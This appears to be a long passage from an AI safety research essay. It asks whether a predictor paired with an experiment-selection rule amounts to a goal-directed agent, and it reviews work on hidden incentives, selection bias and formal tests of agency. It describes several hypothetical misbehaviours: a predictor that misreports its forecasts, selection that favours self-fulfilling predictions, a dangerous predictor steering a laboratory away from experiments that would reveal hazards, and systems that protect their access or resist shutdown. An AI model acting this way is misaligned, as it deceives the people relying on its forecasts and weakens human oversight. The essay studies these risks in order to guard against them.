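A hypothetical example with 20 laboratories, each using its own predictor, shows how fast selection can work. Every year, the four laboratories with the worst forecasting records switch to copies of the four best predictors. One predictor misreports its forecasts so that its laboratory keeps running experiment C, whose results are easy to predict. If misreporting always produces a better record than honest forecasting, two laboratories use the misreporting predictor after the first year, four after the second, and all 20 after the sixth.

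### How an outer loop brings out an incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether selection of this kind changes what simple programs learn. Auto-induced distributional shift happens when an algorithm's outputs change its input data. The shift can be good, as when a working collision alarm makes collisions rarer. An incentive to cause a shift exists whenever doing so would improve performance. The incentive is hidden if the learner would not learn to act on it, however long it trained.

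In their first test, the predictor receives no input and guesses two random quantities. Both average 0, so the best guess for each is 0. But whenever its second guess is above 0.5, the first quantity will be exactly 0 at the next step, and therefore easy to predict. If both quantities normally have a variance of 1, the long-run squared errors are as follows.

| Second guess | Error on the first quantity | Error on the second quantity | Total per step |
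|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Just above 0.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The higher guess raises the current step's error by 0.25 and lowers the next step's error by 1. Ordinary gradient training uses only the current step's error, so it pushes the guess back toward 0. In the experiments, systems trained this way almost never learned to act on the incentive.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, with slightly changed settings. The measure of success was still prediction error, but in large populations the learners often moved their second guess above 0.5. Larger populations made this more likely because they contain more outliers for the loop to copy, and shorter intervals made it more likely because the loop copies more often.

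In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. The agent's training counts only the current reward, so it should always defect. It did so under ordinary training, but it often cooperated under population-based training. This matters for the proposal to keep AI systems safe by giving them short horizons. Even if a selector scores one experiment at a time, its developers can bring back a longer horizon by tuning it on a year's results.

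The effect appeared even when the outer loop compared learners after every step, so comparing them over longer periods can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the effect of selection also depends on a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it is collecting the reward for that earlier cooperation, which makes cooperating now look better than it is. They found the same problem without any outer loop in Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards. The agent mostly repeated its preferred action, so its average reward for cooperating came mainly from steps that followed cooperation. It ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, but only from starting conditions the researchers had chosen to favor cooperation.

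Of the everyday practices, these results count most against keeping the version with the best record, because that is what population-based training does. An outer loop that tunes only the settings has less control because it can't copy the weights that cause the shift. Online updating breaks the 2026 rules, but plain gradient updates passed both tests. The Q-learning result suggests that online learning becomes risky when a system evaluates its options using averages shaped by its own behavior.

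### From toy tests to a simulated news site

The group also built a simulated news site with ten types of users and ten types of articles. Showing users an article raised their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The recommender was trained to predict clicks. With population-based training, it became accurate sooner, and both the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The experiment shows that selecting for accuracy can strengthen an existing influence, but it doesn't show how strong the effect is on real websites, because the researchers built the influence into the simulation.

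Population-based training increased the shift only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. Below that, it produced less shift than ordinary training. If laboratory predictors behaved similarly, a weak one could pass a test for steering that its more accurate successor would fail, which is worrying for anyone who plans to extrapolate from tests of early systems.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner makes its environment easier to predict, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. In the two small tests, this reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly its level under ordinary training, although agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time in the worst case, with ten learners and selection after every step. On the news site, context swapping made no significant difference.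 The researchers think it was unsuited to that setting because the copies become different over time, so the best predictions for one are no longer the best for another.

Real laboratories would probably resemble the news site more than the small tests, since one laboratory may study yeast and another alloys. A simpler remedy, which the 2026 rules allow, is to compare versions on a fixed set of past results that none of them could have influenced. But old results are weak evidence of how accurate a predictor will be on new kinds of experiments, so laboratories will be tempted to look at field records.

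A predictor doesn't need to understand its own influence for this to happen. In 2019 the AI researcher Abram Demski wrote a story about whether the Predict-O-Matic, an imaginary machine built only to predict, would learn to make self-fulfilling prophecies. John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that the machine's model of the world might include the Predict-O-Matic as just another object that seems to make accurate predictions. Such a machine would have no obvious reason to plan around its own effects. Maxwell's reply is a good answer to the worry about deliberate manipulation, but it doesn't address selection among versions of the predictor. The predictor in the first test had no model of the world, and the outer loop still selected guesses that changed what came next.

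### Why exact Bayesian updating tolerates selected experiments

Even if nothing rewards Q₁ for shaping D₂, its forecasts still helped to choose what D₂ contains. Data gathered in this way might seem bound to mislead Q₂. For a learner that applies Bayes' rule exactly, they don't. Let xᵢ be the i-th experiment and yᵢ its result. The probability of the whole record under a hypothesis H is

P(record | H) = Π P(xᵢ | earlier record) · P(yᵢ | xᵢ, H)

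where Π means that the terms for all the experiments are multiplied together. The first factor describes how the selector chose. It has the same value under H1 and H2, because the selector sees only the earlier record and not which hypothesis is true. When Bayes' rule compares the two hypotheses, that factor cancels, leaving only the results:

P(H1 | record) / P(H2 | record) = [P(H1) / P(H2)] · Π [P(yᵢ | xᵢ, H1) / P(yᵢ | xᵢ, H2)]

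*What You Don't Know Won't Hurt You* (2026) derives the same cancellation for researchers who decide which events in a catalog to examine again. They can base each decision on everything observed so far without modeling how they decided, provided that the analysis includes all the data behind the decision. The retraining loop also has a natural Bayesian form, as in *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, where the posterior from one round of observations becomes the prior for the next.

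The tolerance holds even when experimenters want a particular answer and stop once the data favor it. Suppose 1,000 laboratories all hope H1 is true, which it is for 500 of them. Each repeats B until the probability of H1 reaches 0.9. A positive result multiplies the odds of H1 by 9 and a negative one divides them by 9, so a laboratory stops as soon as it has one more positive than negative. All 500 laboratories where H1 is true eventually stop. Where H2 is true, only one in nine ever does, or about 56. H1 is therefore true in 500 of the 556 laboratories that stop, or 90%, which matches their posteriors.

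By the same reasoning, a dishonest Q₁ could not push an exact posterior toward a false hypothesis by influencing which experiments the laboratory runs. It could only keep the laboratory ignorant. If its false forecasts led the laboratory to run C for ten years, the probability of H1 would still be 0.5, which is well calibrated but useless.

### Missing results

The cancellation applies to the choice of experiments but not to results that someone leaves out. If the staff rerun B after every negative result and report only the second result, as in the earlier example, a reported positive should raise the probability of H1 from 0.5 to 0.84. A learner that assumes B was run only once raises it to 0.9.

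Statisticians have disagreed about whether the way data were selected should change a Bayesian's conclusions. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) cites Philip Dawid's 1994 argument that selection should make no difference, because the posterior takes all the data into account. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) describes this as the predominant Bayesian view until recent years. But the 2008 paper reports a counterexample by Mandel and Rinott, in which someone estimates a chance of success but sees only the experiments that had at least two successes. This filter changes the correct answer if all the experiments share the same chance of success, but not if each experiment's chance is drawn separately. A laboratory testing H1 is in the shared case, since H1 is either true in every run or false in every run.

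Non-Bayesian tests need a correction even when the record is complete. If a laboratory runs 20 experiments on effects that don't exist and applies the usual 5% test to the most striking result, it has a 64% chance of a false discovery. *Post-ADC Inference* (2026) makes tests valid again after active data collection by conditioning on the whole process that selected the data and the question.

Good records are therefore a safety measure in the retraining loop. D₂ should contain the forecasts and earlier results that the selector used, along with every failed or repeated run. If a technician vetoes an experiment after seeing a preliminary reading, D₂ should include that reading too.

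### Learners that only approximate Bayes' rule

A neural network usually learns by reducing its average error on its training examples, and that average depends on which examples the selector collected. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) call this distortion statistical bias in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*. Suppose that 90 of 100 possible experiments resemble C, with a loss of 0.08 bits each, and the other ten resemble B, with a loss of 1 bit each. The true average loss is 0.17 bits. If the selector spends half its runs on the ten that resemble B, the average in the training data is 0.54 bits, and those ten have five times as much weight in training as they have in the true average.

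The correction is to give less weight to examples that the selector was likely to pick. When a program chooses from a pool of N examples and labels M of them, each at most once, Farquhar and colleagues multiply the loss on the m-th choice by

v = 1 + [(N − M) / (N − m)] · [1 / ((N − m + 1) · q) − 1]

where q is the probability with which the program picked that example. If it picks at random, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. The weights are also 1 if it eventually labels the whole pool, because then there is no selection left to correct.

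This works fully only if every example has some chance of being selected, as with the weighted scores that Chen and colleagues use to keep forecasters honest. If a selector always takes the top-ranked experiment, the estimate leaves out the losses on experiments the selector never picks. Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking at random a small part of the time, but this has the same drawback as before if the list includes dangerous experiments.

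How much the bias matters depends on the learner. For example, say the true response to a setting x is x/(1 + x), which levels off, but the learner can fit only a straight line through zero. With settings spread evenly between 0 and 1, it learns a slope of 0.58. If the selector always measures at x = 1, the slope is 0.50, and the average squared error over the range more than doubles. Spreading 10% of the measurements evenly over the range leaves the slope at about 0.50, but the learner recovers 0.58 if the data are also weighted to correct for the uneven selection.

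Farquhar and colleagues found that their correction helps in linear regression, where each measurement affects the whole fitted line. In large neural networks, where an example mostly affects predictions for similar inputs, the correction was often useless or even harmful. The uncorrected bias seemed to make the networks generalize better. This is somewhat reassuring, but the benefit appeared when the networks had relatively little data, and better average accuracy doesn't guarantee accuracy on the few questions a guardrail depends on.

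Using a Bayesian neural network does not solve the problem either. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) finds the same bias in the training loss of these networks, which only approximate a posterior, and notes that almost all work on active learning for neural networks ignores it.

The Scientist AI's training objective offers some protection, because the exact posterior minimizes it no matter which questions receive the most weight, so a perfectly trained predictor would not have this bias. A partly trained one will probably be most accurate where earlier predictors led the selector to collect plenty of data. Its errors elsewhere then affect the next choice of experiment, and if the model leaves out the truth, the system can keep collecting data that seem to confirm the model, as in Cang's trials with the hidden peak.

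### Whether the data are still neutral

The 2026 safety argument depends on the prior and the dataset being "purely epistemic inputs", meaning they only inform the predictor's beliefs. In particular, nobody should have picked the data so that the resulting posterior causes some effect once people use it. Bengio and colleagues think this would be difficult to do on purpose and very unlikely to happen by accident, and they leave deliberate attacks outside the paper's scope. Their assumption is plausible for a large collection of texts and measurements that many people gathered for different reasons, but less so when a single selection rule, using predictions from successive versions of one predictor, determines a growing share of the data.

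Expected information gain comes close to meeting the assumption, since it favors neither H1 nor H2 and scores data only by how informative they are. But it counts only information about the hypotheses in its formula. Suppose current evidence gives a 5% probability that B produces a toxic byproduct, and a cheap test would settle the matter. The test provides no information about H1 or H2, so it scores zero and the selector never picks it. After 100 rounds the guardrail still uses the 5% estimate, and if its threshold allows that much risk, the laboratory keeps running B. This happens even though no one has attacked the data and every forecast is honest. The laboratory would have to schedule such safety tests separately, whatever their score.

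Bengio and colleagues also need the data to be informative, so that as the dataset grows, it reveals everything about the world's causal structure that observation could reveal. A selector that permanently ignores one kind of experiment may prevent that, however many results it collects.

Their formal model has a related gap. It includes variables that represent which observations end up in the dataset, but treats them as exogenous, meaning nothing else in the model causes them. In the retraining loop, Q₁'s answers help cause them. The cancellation in Bayes' rule suggests that this is harmless if D₂ records everything the selector used, though the paper doesn't work through this case. Consequence-invariance doesn't fill the gap, because it only concerns different futures, and Q₁'s answers and their effects on D₂ are already in the past when Q₂ trains.

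The safety bound applies to each training run separately. If every run has at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous predictor, 100 runs have at most a one-in-10,000 chance of producing at least one. This added risk would be modest if the runs were otherwise unconnected, but each run's data help to define the next run's target. A dangerous Q₁ could steer the laboratory away from experiments that would reveal a hazard. Q₂ might then match the posterior for D₂ perfectly and count as safe under the theorem, while missing the same hazard.

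A laboratory could guard against this by setting aside part of every dataset for experiments that no predictor helped to choose. It could then train one predictor on that part alone and another on all the data, and investigate whenever the first gives a much higher estimate of some harm than the second.

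## Tests of whether the whole system pursues a goal

Training two predictors and comparing them can expose a biased forecast, but it doesn't show whether an honest predictor and a selector together pursue a goal. They use the same formula as planning robots, which suggests that they do. Researchers have also proposed explicit tests of agency. Applying these to each part and then to the whole shows whether the goal comes from one part or from the combination.

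### Dennett's intentional stance

Most of these tests build on an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three ways to predict what a thing will do. The physical stance uses its material and the laws of physics. The design stance uses what it was built to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. With the intentional stance, we treat it as having beliefs and desires and work out what it should do given both. Dennett's view, as *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarizes it, is that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict its behavior.

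The design stance is enough to predict the selector alone, because the selector always returns the name next to the largest number. Attributing beliefs to the predictor alone is helpful, since we can often guess its answer about experiment B by asking what a well-informed person would believe. Adding a desire doesn't improve the guess. Attributing both beliefs and a desire helps with the joined system, because someone who has never seen the code or the forecasts can then still predict that the system will pick whichever experiment best separates H1 from H2.

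Assuming the joined system has a goal saves little work in predicting its choice among three experiments, but with 10 trillion combinations of settings, it may be the only practical way to predict anything about the choice. By Dennett's standard, the system therefore has a goal, and this becomes clearer as the list of candidates grows. The standard sets no threshold for how much the assumption must help with prediction, and later researchers have made it precise in different ways.

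### Would it adapt?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Their main example is a mouse that usually finds cheese on its right and so goes right. If the cheese were usually on the left, and the mouse had a chance to learn this, it would go left.

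To apply the definition, they draw a diagram of what affects what and give each event a rule that governs it. In the laboratory, the forecasts affect which experiment runs, the experiment and the true hypothesis affect the result, and the result affects how much the laboratory learns. The rules are the predictor's weights, the selector's code, the workings of the instruments, and the formula for information gain. The test is to change a rule late in this chain, let the system learn of the change, and see whether its behavior changes. A change in behavior counts as evidence of a goal only if it would disappear once the system's output no longer affected anything. Otherwise the system may only be tracking the world, as a thermometer does.

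Suppose a technician swaps two instruments, so that experiments A and B exchange their chances of a positive result. The selector's code stays the same, so the selector alone is not an agent. The predictor changes its forecasts for both experiments once it has information about the swap. It would change them just as much if nobody used its answers, so it isn't adapting to the effects of those answers. A better check is to change what the laboratory does with the answers, for instance by putting a minus sign in the selection rule. An honest predictor still gives B chances of 0.9 and 0.1. This agrees with the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, which distinguishes forecasting the consequences of an answer from choosing the answer for its consequences.

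The joined system picks A instead of B after the swap. Unlike most systems trained by reinforcement learning, it needs no retraining, because news of the swap can go into the context of the predictor's next question. Kenton and colleagues say that a system trained by reinforcement learning generally isn't an agent by their definition once its weights are frozen, because it would adapt only if someone retrained it.

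The joined system fully meets the definition of an agent if it controls the laboratory, but not if it only advises the staff. Suppose the staff ignore its proposals and run C every day. The predictor is asked "If the laboratory runs A, will the result be positive?", so the system would still switch its proposal from B to A after the swap, whereas an agent's response would disappear once its output stopped mattering. Now suppose a robot carries out every choice, so that choosing an experiment and running it are one event. The output then stops mattering only if something further along breaks, such as the detector. In that case every expected gain is zero, and the system has no reason to prefer one experiment over another.

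This gives some support to Karnofsky's claim that printing a recommendation differs from carrying it out. An adviser that gives the same recommendation whether or not anyone follows it has no incentive to be persuasive. A small change in wording would remove this protection. If the predictor were asked "If the system proposes A, will the result be positive?", the proposals would adapt to the staff's habits, and even the adviser would count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their labels depend on which variables the modeler includes, and that choice makes a practical difference here.

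### Including the process that made it

The verdicts change again if the test covers the process that created each part. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermostat, which would not adapt if its heater started cooling the room. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent. The same is true of the selector and its programmer, who would have written a different formula if experiments worked differently.

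Whether the predictor is part of an agent with goals in the laboratory depends on how it is trained. Consequence-invariant training doesn't respond to what the predictor's answers cause there, so counting the training as part of the system doesn't make the predictor such an agent. If developers instead keep the version with the best record in use, they may favor one whose false forecasts lead the laboratory to run C. Cutting the link between forecasts and the choice of experiment would remove their reason to favor that version. The predictor and the developers' selection process together are an agent, even if each version of the predictor has frozen weights and no aims.

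The joined system resembles another of Kenton and colleagues' examples, the actor-critic system. In this common reinforcement learning design, a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor follows the critic's advice. Kenton and colleagues say that a diagram showing only the critic as an agent wrongly suggests that nothing in the system is trying to influence the reward. They get the right answer by showing both as agents or by merging them into one. Similarly, someone who audits only the predictor could correctly find that it has no interest in which experiment runs, but wrongly conclude the same about the whole system.

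The critic counts as an agent in this example because it learns to make its predictions match the reward. By the same logic, a predictor in training counts as an agent if the diagram includes its training loss. Its only target would then be a good fit to a fixed dataset, and nothing that happens in the laboratory can improve that fit.

The other example is a recommendation system that optimizes the clicks predicted by a model of its user instead of real clicks. Tom Everitt and other colleagues proposed this design in 2021 to remove the incentive to change the user's opinions. *Discovering Agents*, which Everitt co-wrote, points out that developers usually fit such a model to past clicks. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the model would be different, and so would the recommendations, which means the system would still be adapting to its influence on people. An experiment selector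 has the same problem if its score depends on how staff will react and its predictor learned their reactions from old records.

### Goal-directedness in bits

MacDermott and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a number, called maximum-entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. For a single choice, the calculation starts with the expected value u(x) of each option x under the assumed goal. The system should then choose x with probability

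p(x) = exp(β·u(x)) / Σ exp(β·u(x′))

where the sum runs over all n options and β represents competence. When β is 0 the choice is random, and when β is very large the system nearly always picks the best option. For any average level of success, this is the most random behavior that achieves it, so the formula adds no assumptions beyond the goal. The score uses whichever β predicts the actual choices best:

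score = max over β of E[log₂ p(x)] + log₂ n

For example, a mouse with two directions to choose from scores 0.28 bits if it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time and 1 bit if it always does.

If a selector always picks B and the assumed goal is information gain, p(B) approaches 1 as β grows, because B has the highest expected gain. log₂ p(B) then approaches 0, so the score is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, the highest possible with three options.

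The next goal to test is a positive result, the first outcome. Its chance is 0.5 for A and B and 0.99 for C. A positive β makes C the most likely choice, so it predicts B worse than a random guess. A very negative β rules out C and splits the probability evenly between A and B, which gives B 1/2 instead of 1/3, for a score of 0.58 bits. The system therefore seems to avoid positive results, but it avoids C only because C is uninformative. MacDermott and colleagues note that their score is as high for avoiding an outcome as for pursuing it, and suggest a minus sign for systems that do worse than chance, which the table uses.

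| Assumed goal | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Score for always picking B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.029 | 0.531 | 0 | 1.58 bits |
| A positive result | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99 | −0.58 bits |
| H1 ends at 0.8 or higher | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.58 bits |
| B runs, whatever it shows | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.58 bits |

Three of these goals, including the one biased toward H1, explain the choice of B equally well. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that any system with predictable behavior gets the maximum score if the assumed goal is to do what it does.

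An auditor who saw only one round could not tell a fair selector from a biased one, so the auditor needs to observe choices in different situations. If the technician swaps the instruments half the time, the selector picks A half the time. The goal of gaining information still scores 1.58 bits, but a preference for B scores only 0.08. After a positive result from B, the selector runs B again, whereas a system that favored H1 would switch to A or C. Averaged over those two turns, the goal of favoring H1 scores only 0.25 bits.

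By the same score, neither part has this goal alone. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect, so a predictor whose answers nobody uses scores zero for information gain. A selector given random numbers instead of forecasts picks each experiment a third of the time, regardless of which would be most informative, so it also scores zero. Together, the predictor and selector score 1.58 bits.

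A high score is strong evidence of a goal, but it doesn't measure danger. The maximum score rises with the number of options, so a choice among 10 trillion settings could score 43 bits even if every setting were harmless. The score is also lower when a goal is easier to reach. In MacDermott and colleagues' test on a small grid, the score for optimal behavior fell from 37.8 to 21.4 when the target grew from one square to two, because a random route was then more likely to reach it.

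### The three pillars and the parts

The three pillars of agency are intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (means of acting), so this test also considers what the system can do. The predictor has the intelligence, and the selector adds a goal. The selector also adds some affordances, because it turns forecasts into an instruction that a person or machine can carry out. The candidate list limits these to three laboratory procedures.

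| Test | Predictor alone | Selector alone | Joined system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | Beliefs help to predict it, but desires don't | Neither helps | Both help |
| Causal definition, no retraining | Not an agent | Not an agent | An agent if the laboratory carries out its choices |
| Causal definition, including the process that made it | Depends on the training | An agent | An agent |
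| Maximum-entropy score for information gain | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Three pillars | Intelligence | A narrow goal | All three, with the means capped by the list |

The maximum-entropy score would be the same if A, B and C were three ways of releasing a virus, as long as the forecasts were the same. The pillars would reflect the difference, but there is no standard way to combine them into one score.

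### Measurements on language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate trying from ability. They define goal-directedness as how far a model uses the capabilities it has toward a given goal:

goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of random choices, and R* is what the model would achieve if it fully used its capabilities. A weak model can therefore score 1 by fully using its capabilities, while a strong model that doesn't can score much less.

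In their most relevant task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks out of three, four or five. It could measure each block any number of times, with random errors of about 10%. To estimate R*, they separately asked each model to find the height of a single block. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, with 30 random seeds per task. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, said it should probably measure again, but continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Encouraging the models in the prompt helped but did not close the gap.

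These models are now old, and the researchers tested only goals given in the prompt, with no scaffold around the model. Their formula still gives an idea of what a scaffold adds. On the forecasts for A, B and C, random choice yields 0.187 bits on average, and the best choice yields 0.531. The selector always makes the best choice, so it scores exactly 1, as it would on any other table of forecasts, however long. In the biology study described earlier, the language model Ibis0 chose experiments poorly when it answered without reasoning, but a written rule chose well using its forecasts. By this measure, adding the rule made a partly goal-directed system fully goal-directed without changing the model's knowledge.

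Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also looked inside GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, which they had find its way through mazes on grids of 7 to 15 squares a side. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference to its performance, which suggests that it was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. They suspect it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

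The researchers then trained small networks to decode the model's map of the maze from its internal activity. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, about 58% were right on that map, so many apparent lapses in pursuing the goal may have been mistakes about where things were. But the evidence is mostly correlational. Editing the internal activity changed the model's moves only when the researchers edited all layers at once.

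The difference between a missing goal and a mistaken belief matters just as much for an experiment selector. If the predictor wrongly gives C chances of 0.99 and 0.01, the selector always picks C. The system then scores −1.58 bits when judged by the true information gains, as if it were trying to learn nothing, but 1.58 bits when judged by its own forecasts. An auditor of the joined system can calculate both scores without decoding anything, because the forecasts pass through readable code.

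An auditor could also run a test based on the useless key, offering to extend the system's laboratory access when no further experiments are planned. A system that followed only the one-step rule would never accept. One that sometimes accepted would probably have acquired a preference for access from something other than the rule, perhaps from a language model that proposes its experiments.

Some measures designed for language models don't carry over. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such measures, describes the Functional Intentionality Test, which Chiappetta and Mahari derived partly from American case law about intent. On the test's scale for purpose, a system is at level 0 if it has no representation of a goal and only reacts, level 1 if it can restate its goal but is easy to redirect, and level 2 if it keeps to the goal over a single context or short horizon. The selector can't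 restate its goal, but no prompt could change its formula, so the scale has no good level for a goal that exists only as a line of code.

### Where the tests disagree

The maximum-entropy measure and the causal definition disagree most sharply about an honest predictor connected to a selector. Suppose the predictor can send either the honest table of forecasts, which leads the laboratory to run B, or the false one, which leads it to run C. B yields more information than C. A predictor that always sends the honest table scores 1 bit for information gain on the maximum-entropy measure, the most possible with two options. By the causal definition, it isn't an agent, because it would send the same table even if the selector were changed to pick the least informative experiment.

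The causal definition gives the better answer here. The predictor's honesty happens to help the laboratory, just as the rock's size happens to block the pipe. The maximum-entropy measure would give nearly the same answer if the auditor alternated between the two selection rules and told the predictor which one was in use. The predictor's score would then drop from 1 bit to about 0.06.

However, MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, point out a weakness in the causal definition. The modeler has to decide which variables count as rules and which as events. They show that the method finds an agent in one diagram of the mouse and none in another, although both describe the same situation. The method also gives only a yes or no, while their own score comes in degrees. They suggest combining the two by measuring the score while deliberately changing the environment.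 That seems the most useful plan for a laboratory, which can easily swap instruments and selection rules in a simulation.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such test can be objective, because they think a score shows only how well a chosen model fits a system. They imagine a mouse in a maze without cheese, where wandering about is as good a way to get cheese as any other. The laboratory equivalent is a list that contains only C, which makes the joined system score zero for information gain although its code hasn't changed. They also ask how to tell a mouse that wants this piece of cheese from one that wants any cheese or wants to stop being hungry. When two mice react to each other, the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Staff who learn to anticipate the selector would create a similar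 problem.

These objections are strong when behavior is the only evidence. They matter less for a selector with a written rule, because the code specifies the goal precisely. Reading V would show whether it rewards information about H1 alone or about every hypothesis in the field, which we couldn't learn from watching the system choose B, however many times it did so. If the rule is a trained network, or a language model controls the list, the objections are nearly as strong as when behavior is the only evidence.

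### Whether knowledge is a safer goal

If the joined system has a goal, it could do harm even if that goal is only to find out which hypothesis is true, which sounds safer than wanting the world to be a certain way. Fornasiere and colleagues grant that scientifically illuminating experiments can be harmful. They reply that the Scientist AI doesn't seek experiments, but that reply doesn't cover a system with a selector that chooses them.

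Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that almost any goal can lead a capable system to seek power and preserve itself, even if the goal has nothing to do with people. This includes the goal of gaining knowledge, because a system learns about the world by acting on it. A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues makes part of this argument precise. If a system can affect an outcome only through some intermediate state, it scores at least as high for goals about that state as for goals about the outcome. An experiment affects the laboratory's knowledge only through the laboratory's physical state, including its records. A system that pursues knowledge will therefore score at least as high for goals about the laboratory's physical state as for goals about the laboratory's knowledge.

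The two kinds of goal can still differ in how much a system gains from further access. With only two hypotheses to separate, a selector that values information soon has little left to gain. After one run of B, even 100 more turns are worth at most 0.469 bits. A selector that values positive results can run C in all 100 turns and expect 99 positive results. Similarly, in Bengio and colleagues' worst case, an agent that takes over its own reward signal can collect the maximum reward at every step for as long as it runs, so it always has a reason to prevent a shutdown.

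This advantage comes more from having a question that can be settled than from wanting knowledge. A system that wants a single positive result has a goal about the world, but one run of C will probably satisfy it. By contrast, if an information-seeking system is allowed to add its own hypotheses, its uncertainty can keep rising, and more access may never become worthless to it.

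## Whether the goals belong to the human questioner

A scientist who wants to know whether H1 or H2 is true could say that the goal belongs to the scientist, who had the question first and uses the system to answer it. On this view, the joined system has a goal only in the sense that a taxi has a destination. How far this is true depends on what the scientist supplies.

### What the scientist supplies

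The goal comes mostly from the scientist's question. Asking "H1 or H2?" determines what counts as information, so when the selector picks B, it serves something the scientist wanted. But the question doesn't specify how many resources to use in answering it, and few people who ask a question want it answered no matter how many it takes.

The hypotheses matter almost as much, and they may come from software. Suppose a program adds a third hypothesis, H3, with a probability of 0.2, leaving H1 and H2 at 0.4 each. Under H3, A and B come out positive half the time and C only 1% of the time. C's expected information gain then rises from 0 to 0.653 bits, B's falls to 0.425, and the selector switches to C. Adding H3 may be an excellent suggestion, but the scientist who asked about H1 and H2 is now running an experiment that can't tell them apart. Testing H3 is the scientist's own goal only if the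 scientist agreed that H3 was worth testing.

When the scientist sets a penalty for damage, the trade-off between damage and knowledge is the scientist's too. But a harm that nobody assigned a penalty counts as zero in the score, so the system acts as if that harm doesn't matter, though hardly any scientist would agree.

The candidate list and the scientist's permission limit what the system can do, but they don't give it an aim. Someone who approves one experiment that software picked from 10 trillion is responsible for running it, but did very little of the choosing.

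People stop asking a question when they have learned enough, run out of money or lost interest. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues pointed out that goal-directedness requires a persistent state that keeps track of what the agent values. That state is in the scientist's head if the scientist starts each round of experiments by hand, but in a file if a scheduled program does. The program may keep the system testing H1 for months after the scientist who set the goal has changed jobs and nobody has that goal any longer.

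### A swap test

Researchers can check whose aim a system serves in two steps. They first change the question but keep the predictor, to see whether the system's choice of experiments follows the new question. Then they restore the original question and change the predictor, to see whether any aim remains.

| Question | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it H1 or H2? | 0.029 bits | 0.531 bits | 0 bits | B |
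| Is it H1, H2 or H3? | 0.023 bits | 0.425 bits | 0.653 bits | C |
| Is it H3 or not? | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0.653 bits | C |

Here the choices change with the question, as they should if the aim is the scientist's. In the other swap, the laboratory replaces the predictor with one that someone else trained separately. Two good predictors give similar forecasts, so the system should still pick B for the original question. An aim that came from the original predictor would disappear. Suppose that, over 100 unrelated questions, the system proposes experiments that need internet access 60 times with the original predictor and 20 times with the replacement. Nobody asked for internet access, and the selection rule and candidate list haven't changed, so the difference must come from the predictors. It might only reflect how accurate each predictor is, but the laboratory should check.

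Some tendencies remain after both swaps. When a response keeps growing with the dose, an information-seeking rule picks the largest dose allowed, for almost any question and any accurate predictor. A rule that plans several experiments ahead tends to protect its access to the laboratory, because access helps to answer nearly every question. These tendencies come from the selection rule, its horizon and the list. They are the best evidence against the view that all the goals are the scientist's. A one-step rule choosing among A, B and C shows neither tendency, so that view is about right for the running example.

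The test detects aims, not side effects that nobody asked for. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern (2016), notes that people in many places accuse navigation apps such as Google Maps and Waze of making traffic worse. A driver who enters a new destination gets a new route, so the app passes the first swap. A different but equally good traffic model would probably send drivers down the same side street. No driver wanted a jam there, and the software has no preference for jams. Similarly, if 100 laboratories ask good predictors the same question, the laboratories may all run B and share whatever flaw B has.

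The test also misses influence on the question itself. The essay cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's concern that an oracle's answers might manipulate users into asking easy but useless questions. Such an oracle would pass the test because its choices would follow the question, even though its earlier answers had shaped that question. A laboratory could reduce this risk by writing down its questions before it reads any forecasts.

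### Showing a plan and carrying it out

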